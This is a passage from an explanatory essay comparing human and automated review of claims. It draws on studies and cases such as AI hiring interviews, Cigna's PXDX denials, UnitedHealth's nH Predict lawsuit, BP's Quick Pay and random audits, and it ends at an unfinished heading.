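Choosing an interviewer can also reveal something about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on data from the same experiment. In the model, applicants pick the interviewer they expect to make them look stronger. The effect on applicants depends on whether employers pay attention to the choice and whether applicants know that they do.

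If employers ignore whether an applicant chose a human or a machine interviewer, applicants gain and employers lose. Applicants pick the interview that makes them look better, and employers who take the result at face value hire more people, including more who don't suit the job.

If employers take an applicant's choice of interviewer into account but applicants don't realise it, employers hire more accurately, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose. Once both sides understand how the choice is used, employers and strong applicants still gain slightly, but weak applicants remain worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

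Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak applicants can choose between a human and an AI interviewer, and 60 of the strong and 85 of the weak pick the AI. Then 41% of those who picked the AI are strong, compared with 73% of those who picked the human. An employer comparing two equally middling interviews will therefore prefer the applicant who picked the human. If interviewers were assigned at random, the employer could learn nothing about an applicant from the type of interviewer, and a weak applicant with a middling interview would look the same as any other applicant with a middling interview.

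Strong applicants who pick the AI also lose some credit for that choice, but they can make up for it with a very good interview. Weak applicants can't easily avoid that loss by picking the human, because they would give up whatever made the AI interview easier for them and could look weak in the interview instead.

This is a serious objection to treating choice as a protection for applicants, but it applies only if the employer can see the choice. In the experiment, recruiters knew which in-person applicants had chosen their interviewer because they had asked, but they couldn't see this for remote applicants. An employer could hide the choice from everyone who makes hiring decisions.

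A benefits office can't so easily hide a claimant's request for a human, since caseworkers can usually guess how a claim reached them. In the worked example, 40% of the people who ask for a caseworker have hard claims. A busy caseworker might start to treat the request as a sign that something is wrong with the claim. That would hurt people with valid hard claims, as well as the 45 who asked only because they distrusted the machine.

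### When the human is the problem

Small firms in Tajikistan used to hand their tax declarations to an official, who had to review and sign them. Monthly revenue targets gave officials a reason to raise the amount declared, but they could also take a bribe to lower it. *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (Okunogbe and Pouliquen, 2022) studied what happened when firms in the capital, Dushanbe, filed online instead.

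All 1,498 firms in the experiment attended a general tax training session. One randomly chosen group also learned about e-filing, and a contractor then registered its firms for it unless they opted out. In this group 93% of firms used e-filing, compared with about 60% of the others. The gap between the groups let Okunogbe and Pouliquen estimate how e-filing affected firms that took it up because of the help.

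E-filing saved these firms nearly five hours a month, or 40% of the time they spent on taxes. It had no clear effect on the average amount of tax they paid, but it changed who paid. The tax authority scores firms on how likely they are to evade tax. Among firms scoring above the median, e-filing raised tax payments by 108%. Among the rest, payments seemed to fall by about 40%, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Okunogbe and Pouliquen hadn't planned to split the firms this way, so the results call for some caution, but the increase among likely evaders remained when they allowed for differences in sector, staffing and use of technology.

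The likely evaders had probably been getting help from officials, and e-filing cut them off from it. The fall among the other firms may have occurred because officials had known enough about each business to stop it from declaring too little, or because they had forced honest firms to pay too much to meet their own targets. Several firms complained of being forced to overpay in interviews, and one said its real turnover was usually about half of what inspectors wanted it to declare. Okunogbe and Pouliquen think both things happened but can't tell how much each contributed.

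The researchers gave half of the firms a list of four legal ways to deal with tax problems, and the other half the same list plus "made unofficial payments". Firms said only how many of the items they had used, so none had to confess to bribery, and the difference between the two averages shows how common bribes were. E-filing had no clear effect on bribes overall, but it cut them by an estimated 59 percentage points among firms with low evasion scores. That estimate is implausibly large, because only about 14% of comparable firms outside the e-filing group had paid bribes by the same measure, though its direction is more believable. With e-filing, these firms also seemed to pay less tax, so officials had probably been extorting money from them rather than selling them favours.

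Human review can therefore expose a claimant to abuse. The worked example assumes that a caseworker is equally fair to everyone, but a claimant who expects hostility or prejudice may have good reason to choose the machine, even with a hard claim. The hiring experiment hints at this too. Among applicants who answered the survey, 3.3% of those with an AI interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those with a human, although few people in either group reported any.

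The firms that gained most from dealing with an official were the most reluctant to switch to e-filing. Among firms that had to register by themselves, each standard deviation increase in a firm's evasion score made it about 7 percentage points less likely to use e-filing. Firms that had more employees or spent more hours on their taxes were more likely to use it.

When the contractor did the registration, many likely evaders signed up too, but 22% of them stopped e-filing within six months, compared with 9% of the other firms. Okunogbe and Pouliquen suggest that opting out openly would have looked like an admission, so these firms waited and then quietly went back to paper. If so, they recognized the problem that Jabarian and Reshidi model. By the second half of the year, the rise in these firms' tax payments had shrunk by more than half.

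This is the best evidence for sorting by need, though in a rather perverse form. Firms knew from experience how much they gained from dealing with an official, and those with the most to gain queued for hours. But they gained a smaller tax bill, not a more accurate one. E-filing also didn't automate any decisions. It only removed the official who checked declarations on arrival, and other officials still carried out audits.

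### Applying for disability benefits online

Unlike those firms, most people who apply for disability benefits have little experience of the process. *The Effect of Lower Transaction Costs on Social Security Disability Insurance* (Foote, Grosz and Rennane, 2019) studies what happened after the US Social Security Administration launched an improved website in December 2008, which made it easier to apply online for insurance payments to people who can no longer work. Online applications rose from 15% of the total in 2008 to more than half by 2014.

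Applying online was faster because people didn't have to wait for an appointment and staff could process the forms more quickly. But Foote and colleagues explain that state offices decided claims the same way however people applied. Staff also had to follow up on most online applications, often because a form was missing. Like taxpayers who file electronically, these applicants chose how to submit a claim, not who would decide it.

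The researchers compared counties with better and worse internet access before and after the change. In counties where access was one standard deviation above average, applications rose by 1.6% and appeals by 2.8%. Awards rose slightly more than applications, so a slightly larger share of applicants succeeded.

This small increase in the success rate is informative. In the researchers' framework, people apply if

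chance of an award × value of the award > cost of applying

Making it easier to apply brings in people who previously didn't think it was worth the trouble. Awards rose faster than applications, which suggests that the old process had been keeping out people whose claims were at least as good as everyone else's. Easier appeals could also explain part of the increase in awards, because some people who would once have given up after a refusal now appealed and won.

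After the website launched, applications rose most among people over 55, and appeals rose most among those under 30. Older people use the internet less, but lawyers and other helpers could now file online for them, which may partly explain the rise in their applications. Applications also rose most in rural areas, where the trip to an office is presumably longer.

The study gives some support to sorting by means, because the burden of applying had kept out people with good claims. It also supports offering fast routes, because some people with valid claims might never apply if the hardship office offered only caseworkers. These people don't appear among the 1,000 in the worked example.

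### Burdens as a filter

In 1982 the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that making a service slow or awkward can direct help to the people who need it most. Suppose people must queue for five hours to collect £60. Someone who could earn £20 an hour would give up £100 in wages, so they stay away, while someone who could earn only £5 an hour would give up £25, so they join the queue. The hours in the queue are wasted, but the money reaches poorer people without the government having to investigate anyone's income.

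By this reasoning, a slow human route might be good, because only people who really needed a caseworker would wait for one. Caseworkers could then spend their time on the claims where they help most.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out*, tested the theory on American disability programmes by studying closures of the local Social Security offices that help people apply. After a closure, applications from the surrounding area fell by 10%, and the number of people who ended up receiving benefits fell by 16%.

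If the extra trouble had mostly put off people with weak claims, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of applications. Suppose 50 out of every 100 applications used to succeed, and a closure removes 10 applications and 8 successes (16% of 50). Eight of the ten missing applications would then have succeeded, compared with half of all applications before the closure, so the people who gave up had better claims on average than those who carried on.

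That calculation assumes that everyone who still applied was as likely to succeed as before. Some may have failed because they had less help with their paperwork or medical records. That would be a different kind of harm, but the theory still wouldn't hold, since people with good claims would be rejected.

The closures had the largest effects on people with moderately severe conditions and on those with little education. Moderately severe conditions are probably the closest thing to hard cases in this evidence, because an examiner can fairly easily approve the most severe claims and reject the mildest.

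In an earlier version of the study, from 2017, Deshpande and Li report that better-off applicants rushed to apply before their office closed, and some switched to the website afterwards. Poorer applicants did neither, and their applications fell much more. Both groups could use the website, but it helped mainly people who knew about the closure and could manage without help.

The 2017 version attributes 72% of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices and only 3% to longer journeys. Yet the average wait for people who walked in rose by only 4.4 minutes, and processing took only three more days. Lost time alone could explain the response only if people valued their time at about $100 an hour, surely far more than most disability applicants could earn. The longer waits must have reflected other problems too, such as unanswered phones or rushed staff.

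This explains why the result contradicts Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory, in which a burden is hardest on capable people because they have better things to do. Here it was hardest on people with little education, who find complicated forms more difficult or even impossible to complete and have fewer alternatives when an office is closed.

The theory did hold in an Indonesian experiment that Deshpande and Li discuss. Some households had to apply for a welfare programme in person instead of being enrolled automatically, which mostly deterred richer households. One difference is that the Indonesian households went from no burden to a small one, whereas the American applicants' burden was already heavy and got heavier. A short form might therefore deter people who hardly need a caseworker, while a month's wait might deter people who do need one.

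The closures are the strongest evidence here for sorting by means. They still differ from a choice between a machine and a human, because the local offices didn't decide claims and people who gave up got no decision. But hardship claimants are probably more like the applicants affected by the closures than like the firms in Tajikistan, which dealt with the same official month after month and knew exactly what they would lose by filing online. Someone who applies for a hardship payment once has no such experience.

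Waiting for money is also a worse filter than the queue Nichols and Zeckhauser had in mind. An hour in a queue costs a high earner more than a low earner, but a month without £800 is hardest on someone with no savings. If the hardship office's caseworkers were as fast as its machine, all 100 people with hard claims would choose a caseworker, as would the 45 who distrust the machine, and 69% of the caseworkers' claims would be hard. With the 30-day wait, only 40% are. The wait turns away 70 people whom a caseworker would have helped and none of the 45 who would have done better with the machine.

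## Where hard claims end up in automated claims handling

At the hardship office, 70 of the 100 people with hard claims took the machine's decision because they couldn't wait. In insurance, the insurer usually makes that choice, so it could in principle pay easy claims at once and send every hard one to a person, however urgently the claimant needs the money. It would need software that can recognise a hard claim, and a reason to examine that claim more closely.

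### Four kinds of hard claim

Some claims are hard because they are complex, with many documents or interacting rules. Others are unlike past claims or depend on a fact that the form doesn't cover. A claim can also be hard when the claimant can't present it well, perhaps because they are ill, speak little English or have lost their paperwork.

Software can detect complexity fairly easily, since it can count documents, employers and conflicting figures. But a complex claim isn't always a hard one in the sense used here. If a claimant has six part-time jobs and six clear payslips, software may process the claim easily, even if it would take a caseworker all afternoon.

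Software can also measure how much a claim differs from earlier ones, but only in the details that someone recorded. Suppose a foster carer's income stops whenever a child moves out. If the form records only monthly income, the software will find little difference between the carer's claim and the thousands it has already processed from freelancers.

Missing facts are harder still, because when a form leaves out a relevant question, there is no blank box to show that something is missing. For example, a claimant may have £3,000 in a joint account that a former partner controls. If the form has a field for the balance but not for whether the claimant can withdraw it, the software can wrongly refuse the claim with high confidence.

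The software may detect that payslips are missing from a badly presented claim, but it can't determine whether the claimant lost them or never had the job. A caseworker can't tell from the file either, but can phone the employer.

Routing means sending a case to a human because of its features, whatever the claimant chose. Suppose the hardship office's software identifies 50 of the 100 hard claims and routes them to caseworkers, along with 90 easy claims that look hard. Compared with letting the machine decide everything, this prevents 12.5 errors on the hard claims and adds 2.7 on the easy ones. The total falls from 48 to about 38, fewer than the 42 errors the office made when claimants chose for themselves. The 50 hard claims that the software missed still produce 15 errors, and most of those claims probably have missing facts or poor presentation.

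### From the form to the appeal

Automated claims handling starts with intake, when the claimant fills in a form or a doctor's office sends billing codes. Intake limits every later step, because the software can't use a fact that nobody collected.

The software then scores the claim by checking it against fixed rules, comparing it with past claims, or both. It may estimate what the claim should cost, how likely it is to be fraudulent, or how long a patient will need care.

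If a claim is small and passes every check, the insurer can pay it instantly. Overpaying costs the insurer money, so it has good reason to make these checks strict. But claimants may not notice if a standard payment is too low.

Larger or more suspicious claims go to an adjuster, a person who investigates and values them. This step ought to catch hard claims, but an insurer that looks for fraud and high costs is looking for claims that might hurt it. The claimant with the joint account has a small, honest-looking claim that fails a simple rule, so nothing prompts a referral.

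Many US states require a doctor at a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, according to ProPublica. Typically, a nurse screens the claim first, and then the doctor, called a medical director, reviews it.

The last step is an appeal, usually to the insurer first and then to someone outside it. If the software fails to recognise a claim as hard, a person may not read the file until the appeal, and then only if the claimant objects.

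Figures for the share of claims that insurers settle without a person are hard to find, and insurers' own numbers need careful reading. A CVS Health spokesman quoted by California Insider said the company approves more than 95% of "eligible" requests for treatment within 24 hours, many of them instantly. A person could have looked at a request within 24 hours, so this isn't the share that software decided. The figure also can't cover all requests from the company's Medicare Advantage members, because CVS Health denied more than 10% of those in 2024.

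### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, a large American health insurer, automated part of the denial step with a system called PXDX, which uses a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and a medical director signs the denial. According to internal records reviewed by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

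Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. If so, this wasn't human review in any useful sense.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. The records don't show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said it identified claims the company had a right to refuse.

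Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test wasn't "medically necessary". Checking a claim against such a list means matching two codes, which leaves out facts like the symptoms that justified his test.

Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding one required the test. An outside doctor then read the medical record and decided in his favour, seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a doctor, so he was unusually well placed to keep appealing. The first appeal also shows that a human reviewer can decide a hard claim wrongly.

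Before PXDX, patients with small claims had some protection because human review was expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. At a few hundred dollars each, those denials would have cost more than they saved. With PXDX, a doctor spent about a second on each denial, which made the denials profitable, and Cigna added the test.

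Appeals did little to change this calculation. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 claims of $350 each, five patients appeal, and all five win. The insurer pays $1,750 plus the cost of handling five appeals, instead of $35,000. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If that rate held for the 300,000 claims, about 285,000 ended without anyone opening the file.

### Four in five appeals succeed

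The best recent figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people. Nearly all members need prior authorisation, the insurer's approval in advance, for some kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

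Of every 1,000 denials, about 115 led to an appeal, and about 93 of those appeals succeeded. That success rate of about four in five can't be applied to all denials, because people choose whether to appeal and are more likely to do so if they have a strong case or a determined doctor. We know nothing about the other 885 denials, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 were correct, to 97.8%, if all were mistaken.

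Both extremes are implausible. The true rate is probably lower among people who didn't appeal than among those who did, but it could still be high, because people too ill or confused to present a claim properly are also less likely to appeal.

A higher appeal rate does not always mean a lower success rate. In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of the time, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. We would expect this if only the strongest cases go forward when appeals are rare. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, however, Kaiser had both the lowest share of denials appealed, at 1.6%, and the lowest success rate, at 51%. CVS Health had the highest share appealed, at 19.9%, and reversed more than 90% of the denials that people challenged.

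A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a required document. In that case, the denial was reasonable given the file, even though the patient had a valid claim. The patient may still have waited longer for care.

These KFF figures combine decisions made by people and by machines. They show that appeals catch some wrong denials, but that nearly nine in ten denials are never appealed.

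### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A widely repeated claim that UnitedHealth uses an AI with a "90% error rate" rests on the same kind of evidence. It comes from a lawsuit that Gene Lokken's family and others filed against the insurer in November 2023. The case concerns a program called nH Predict and care after a hospital stay, mostly in nursing facilities.

According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then predicts how long the patient will need care. A patient who recovers slowly for a reason outside those factors would be a hard case for such a program, because it would match them with many patients who had already gone home.

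The complaint alleges that over 90% of the denials that patients challenge are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. As Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the 90% covers only challenged denials. Together, the two figures would establish a mistake in about two of every 1,000 denials and leave the rest unknown. The 0.2% is also doubtful, because the complaint takes it from a study of a different kind of insurance, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. KFF's figure for Medicare Advantage is more than 50 times as high.

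Lokken's own case wouldn't count as an error in the overturn rate. He was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group agrees in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that appeals were submitted for him and that it didn't cover the later care. The denial was either correct or a mistake that the appeals failed to catch, and the overturn rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

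The central dispute is over what the humans did. The plaintiffs allege that staff had to keep stays within 1% of the length nH Predict predicted or face discipline. UnitedHealth denies this and the other allegations, and has named the medical directors who reviewed the plaintiffs' claims. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that nH Predict is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

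If that target applied to each patient, it would leave almost no room for judgement, since 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours. A target for the average stay would be looser, because one patient could stay longer if another left early, but a reviewer who extended one patient's stay would still have a reason to shorten someone else's.

The judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty to act in good faith. The plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the question is whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. The March *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to disclose how it developed and used nH Predict, how its internal AI board oversaw the program, and how the company evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth doesn't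 have to hand over the source code.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict tool. This suggests that the new process changed decisions, but a higher denial rate could mean more mistakes or less unnecessary care. The court postponed ruling on whether nH Predict decides coverage.

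By September 2026, the court had not yet allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of all affected patients. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave them until December 31, 2026 to request permission, and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Humana and Cigna face similar lawsuits, according to Potter.

### Quick Pay after the BP oil spill

In all these cases the insurer chose the route. The closest real example of claimants choosing between speed and individual assessment involved no AI. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in April 2010, the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, used a $20 billion fund to pay people for lost income, starting with emergency payments. From December 2010, anyone who had already received a payment could choose among three options, which BDO Consulting's *Independent Evaluation of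 the Gulf Coast Claims Facility* (2012) describes.

| | Quick Pay | Interim payment | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it paid | $5,000 to a person, $25,000 to a business | Past losses | Past and future losses |
| Further proof of loss | None | Required | Required |
| Earlier payments deducted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right to sue | Given up | Kept | Given up |

Quick Pay claimants would be paid within two weeks, according to Claims Journal (2010). The facility only had to check whether the claimant was a person or a business, had received an earlier payment and had already signed away the right to sue. The first people to ask for a full review waited about two months for it to start, because claim forms came out on December 18, 2010, but the facility didn't begin assessing losses until February 18, 2011. After that, the time depended heavily on the paperwork and on how complex the claim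 was.

By August 19, 2011, the facility had paid $1.21 billion through Quick Pay and $901 million in final payments after full review, according to Insurance Journal (2011). These totals don't show how many people chose each option, but they can be used to estimate a minimum for Quick Pay. If every Quick Pay recipient had been a business, there would have been about 48,500, nearly a quarter of the 204,434 claimants who had received any money by then. Most recipients were probably individuals, which would make the true number higher. If four in five were individuals, the total would be about 135,000.

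Feinberg said Quick Pay would suit people who were satisfied with their emergency payment and people who lacked the documents for a larger claim. The first group mostly had easy claims, but the second included people with real losses who couldn't present them well, so some of the hardest claims went to the fast route by design.

This was probably a good deal for many of those people. The machine at the hardship office can reject a valid claim, but Quick Pay gave the same amount to everyone who qualified. People without the right papers could fare badly under full review. Some claimants had to produce a document from the time of the spill, such as a cancelled contract, that linked their loss to the spill. BDO Consulting found that only 2.8% of the individuals and 11.3% of the businesses who needed such a document produced one.

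Those figures exaggerate the risk for people eligible for Quick Pay. Under the final rules, anyone who had already received a payment only had to prove a loss, and the facility would presume the spill had caused it. The facility published those rules on February 18, so people who took Quick Pay in the first two months had to choose before they knew how easy full review would be for them.

An individual who could prove a loss often risked little by choosing full review, because the facility's minimum final offer to individuals was $5,000, the same as Quick Pay. BDO Consulting describes one claimant who was due $7,385. Taking Quick Pay would have cost that person $2,385, so waiting 100 days for full review would have been worthwhile if each day of waiting cost them less than about $24.

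Quick Pay was riskier for people whose losses were still growing. Feinberg warned, "You cannot come back later." Lawyers and politicians criticised the option, and the attorneys general of the Gulf states urged people to consider any final offer carefully because future damage was uncertain (Claims Journal, 2010). Feinberg had also said that waiting was risky because later lump-sum offers might be less generous (Insurance Journal, 2010).

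The attorneys general had a point. The facility estimated future losses by multiplying a claimant's proven loss for the rest of 2010 by a fixed factor. The factor for shrimp and crab harvesters was two at first, and the facility later raised it to four. After the increase, a shrimper with a proven loss of $4,000 could claim $16,000 in future losses instead of $8,000, before deductions, unless they had already signed the Quick Pay release. In December 2010 nobody knew how long the fishery would take to recover, so neither a machine nor an adjuster could have found the answer in the shrimper's file.

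The interim payment was meant to let people in this position get some money without giving up their rights. But it required proof and had the same slow start as full review, so it was least useful to people who were short of both documents and time.

After a year, the facility said it had "largely succeeded" but had "not been perfect" (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). By March 2011 the US Coast Guard had reviewed 370 appeals and sided with the facility every time (Insurance Journal, 2011). BDO Consulting later found errors that had cost almost 7,300 claimants more than $64 million. It also found more than 2,600 people whom the facility had wrongly denied but couldn't pay, because their files didn't contain enough information to work out a loss. The zero overturn rate in the Coast Guard appeals was no better a guide to the number of mistakes than Medicare Advantage's 80.7%.

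Quick Pay is still useful evidence about the choice between a machine and a human, because nobody accepted or refused it based on how much they trusted software. Speed, certainty and less paperwork were enough to attract tens of thousands of claimants. But the facility offered all three together, so we can't tell how many people would have taken $5,000 for speed alone.

### The £75,000 offer to sub-postmasters

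A British scheme offered a much larger fixed sum. The Post Office's Horizon accounting software had shown shortfalls in branch accounts that didn't exist, and many sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, covered them with their own money. The Horizon Shortfall Scheme compensates those who weren't convicted. In March 2024 the government announced that eligible claimants could take a fixed £75,000 or have their losses assessed individually.

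The fixed offer of £75,000 is excellent for someone with modest losses. A claimant whose full assessment would produce £30,000 gains £45,000 by accepting it and avoids the wait. If the assessment would produce £200,000, accepting the offer costs the claimant £125,000. Even if that assessment took two years, the claimant would have to lose more than about £171 a day by waiting for the fixed offer to be the better choice.

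The largest claims are likely to be hard in several ways. A sub-postmaster who lost a business, a home and their health has a complex claim, and may no longer have the accounts to prove it. If that person accepts £75,000, the scheme settles a hard claim quickly without assessing its value.

The government also promised to top up earlier settlements of less than £75,000 to that fixed sum, so people didn't lose out by settling early. The sum would cover the losses of a claimant who had lost £60,000, but less than half the losses of one who had lost £200,000.

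## What human reviewers can learn from the cases that reach them

Human reviewers can correct individual decisions and learn whether the system as a whole works. For example, a caseworker might phone an employer, confirm that a claimant's payslips are genuine, and correct that one decision. If a caseworker notices that the system refuses everyone whose savings are in a joint account they can't use, fixing that fault would help people who never asked for human review.

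Reviewers only need to see the hard cases to correct decisions, but they also need to know how those cases were selected to judge the automated system. When people choose whether a human reviews their case, reviewers can get a badly distorted picture of the system, even if everyone chose freely.

### What 75 claims reveal about the other 925

Suppose the hardship office also runs its machine on the caseworkers' 75 claims, without using the results, and later learns which answers were right. Of these claims, 30 are hard and 45 are easy. The machine would get 9 of the hard claims and about 1 of the easy ones wrong, an error rate of 13.2%, compared with 4.1% on the 925 claims it decided.

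A manager who relied on the caseworkers' figure would think the machine was wrong more than three times as often as it is, and might scrap it even though it serves most claimants well.

The bias can also lead reviewers to underestimate the machine's error rate. If nobody with a hard claim could wait, and 50 people with easy claims chose a caseworker, the reviewers would measure an error rate of 2%. The machine would decide all 100 hard claims, and its real error rate would be 4.9%.

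| Who chooses a caseworker | Machine's error rate on the caseworkers' claims | Machine's error rate on the claims it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people with hard claims, 45 with easy ones | 13.2% | 4.1% |
| 50 people with easy claims | 2% | 4.9% |

Changes over time can mislead the office too. Suppose the wait grows and 20 of the 30 people with hard claims switch to the machine. The machine itself hasn't changed, but it now makes about 44 errors instead of 38 because it decides more hard claims. Meanwhile, the caseworkers see 10 hard claims and 45 easy ones, so the error rate they measure falls from 13.2% to 7.1%, as if the machine had improved a lot.

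If the office could tell which claims were hard, it could correct for this by measuring the error rates on hard and easy claims separately and weighting each rate by how common those claims are. But some claims are hard because of a fact that isn't in the file, so the office can't count them.

### Selective labels

Researchers call this problem selective labels. An earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court may want software that predicts whether a defendant would miss their trial, but it can observe this only for defendants released before trial.

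Medicine has a similar problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors give the definitive test for a disease to only some patients, usually those who already seem ill, they can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test is for everyone else.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the legal disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and they settle unless the plaintiff's estimate is sufficiently higher than the defendant's. For example, if £10,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides £2,000 more in total than settling, they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points.

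Close cases are more likely to produce such a gap. Klerman and Lee show in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that a modest disagreement about the facts of a close case can lead the plaintiff to put their own chance of winning at 50% while the defendant puts it at 16%. In a very weak case, the same disagreement gives estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%. With these costs, the close case would go to trial and the weak one would settle.

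Klerman and Lee report that a large body of evidence confirms that tried cases are unrepresentative. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of trials under certain conditions, has had only modest support. Priest and Klein also thought we could infer nothing about the law or the quality of cases from win rates, but later work suggests this is too pessimistic. We can still learn from selected cases if we know enough about how they were selected.

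The hardship office knows little about why claimants choose human review. They choose according to their savings and how much they trust the automated system, and the form may record neither. Claimants don't bargain with the office, so close cases aren't especially likely to reach a caseworker.

Successful appeals can establish a minimum error rate, even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) considers a social media platform that automatically removes posts. If the platform removes a million posts and restores 47,000 on appeal, it has admitted to an error rate of at least 4.7%. If it had promised to stay below 3%, it has broken that promise. This conclusion would be wrong only if more than 36.2% of the restored posts had deserved removal.

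A successful appeal shows that the automated decision was wrong only if the appeal applied the same standard to the same evidence, so a win based on a newly supplied payslip wouldn't count. A low number of successful appeals doesn't show that the automated decisions are accurate, because it leaves out the cases nobody appealed. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, reviewers can learn what happened in those cases only by sampling them.

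### Why a random audit works

In a random audit, people review automated decisions chosen by chance, rather than because someone requested a review or complained. Hard claims therefore appear in the audit about as often as they do among all the automated decisions, even if nobody can recognise them in advance.

The usual margin of error, which holds for about 95% of samples, is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

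where p is the error rate and n is the number of cases in the sample. Estimating a rate of 4.1% to within two percentage points takes about 380 cases. Because the hardship office's machine decided only 925 claims, a standard correction for small populations reduces this to about 270. An office with 100,000 automated decisions would still need only about 380, so audits are relatively much cheaper for large offices.

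For the hardship office, 270 audits would be more than three times the 75 claims its caseworkers already handle. If the office audited only 75, the margin of error would be about plus or minus four percentage points, so it could hardly tell an excellent machine from a poor one. A small office may have to spread its audit over several months.

Auditors also need to be more careful than ordinary caseworkers. If the hardship office's caseworkers redecided all 925 claims, and their errors were unrelated to the machine's, they would disagree with the machine about 80 times and be wrong in over half of those disagreements. Counting every disagreement as a machine error would give the machine an error rate of 8.7%, more than double the real one.

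The US unemployment system checks its decisions by gathering new evidence. Under a programme that the U.S. Department of Labor oversees, states draw weekly random samples of paid and denied claims for independent investigators to audit. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief from a workers' rights group, explains that investigators interview people again instead of only rereading the file. Each year, they examine at least 150 cases of each of three kinds of denial in every state. Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of denials were improper.

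The audits also help locate the cause. In 2023, 11% of denials for insufficient earnings were improper nationally, compared with 35% in Georgia. Nearly all of Georgia's errors involved incorrect wage records. In California, 97% of these denials contained an error, often because the claimant's more recent earnings weren't checked properly, but most of the people denied weren't entitled to benefits anyway. Appeals would be unlikely to uncover that pattern, because people who would lose regardless have little reason to appeal.

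An audit of Medicare Advantage also shows that appeals can be a misleading guide to how often refusals are wrong. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took a random sample of 250 refusals to authorise care from one week in June 2019. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, estimates that 13% of the refused requests should have been approved under Medicare's rules. An earlier report by the inspector general, which JD Supra summarises, found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed.

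Both figures can be right, because the denials people appeal aren't typical. The 2024 appeals data are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 9% to 98%. If denials were about as accurate in 2024 as in 2019, the actual rate was near the bottom of that range. A random sample of a few hundred files therefore gave a better estimate of the error rate than hundreds of thousands of appeals could.

The reviewers also learned why the denials were wrong. Some insurers had applied requirements that Medicare doesn't have, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others asked for more documents when the medical records were already sufficient. Most of the wrongful refusals to pay came from human mistakes in manual processing or from faulty system settings.

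Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random cases to check a model for detecting fraud in requests for benefit advances. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff review a mixture of requests the model flagged as risky and randomly chosen ones. They aren't told which are which, so they can't defer to the model. The model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection.

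The DWP's fairness analysis measures outcomes only for the requests the model flagged. This can show whether the model refers too many honest people from some age groups, but not whether it misses more fraud in others. The random cases could help show that, if there are enough of them.

An audit is useful only if someone then changes the system. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5% to 10% of its draft decisions for quality review, but a 2019 study cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

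### Whether reviewers lose their skill

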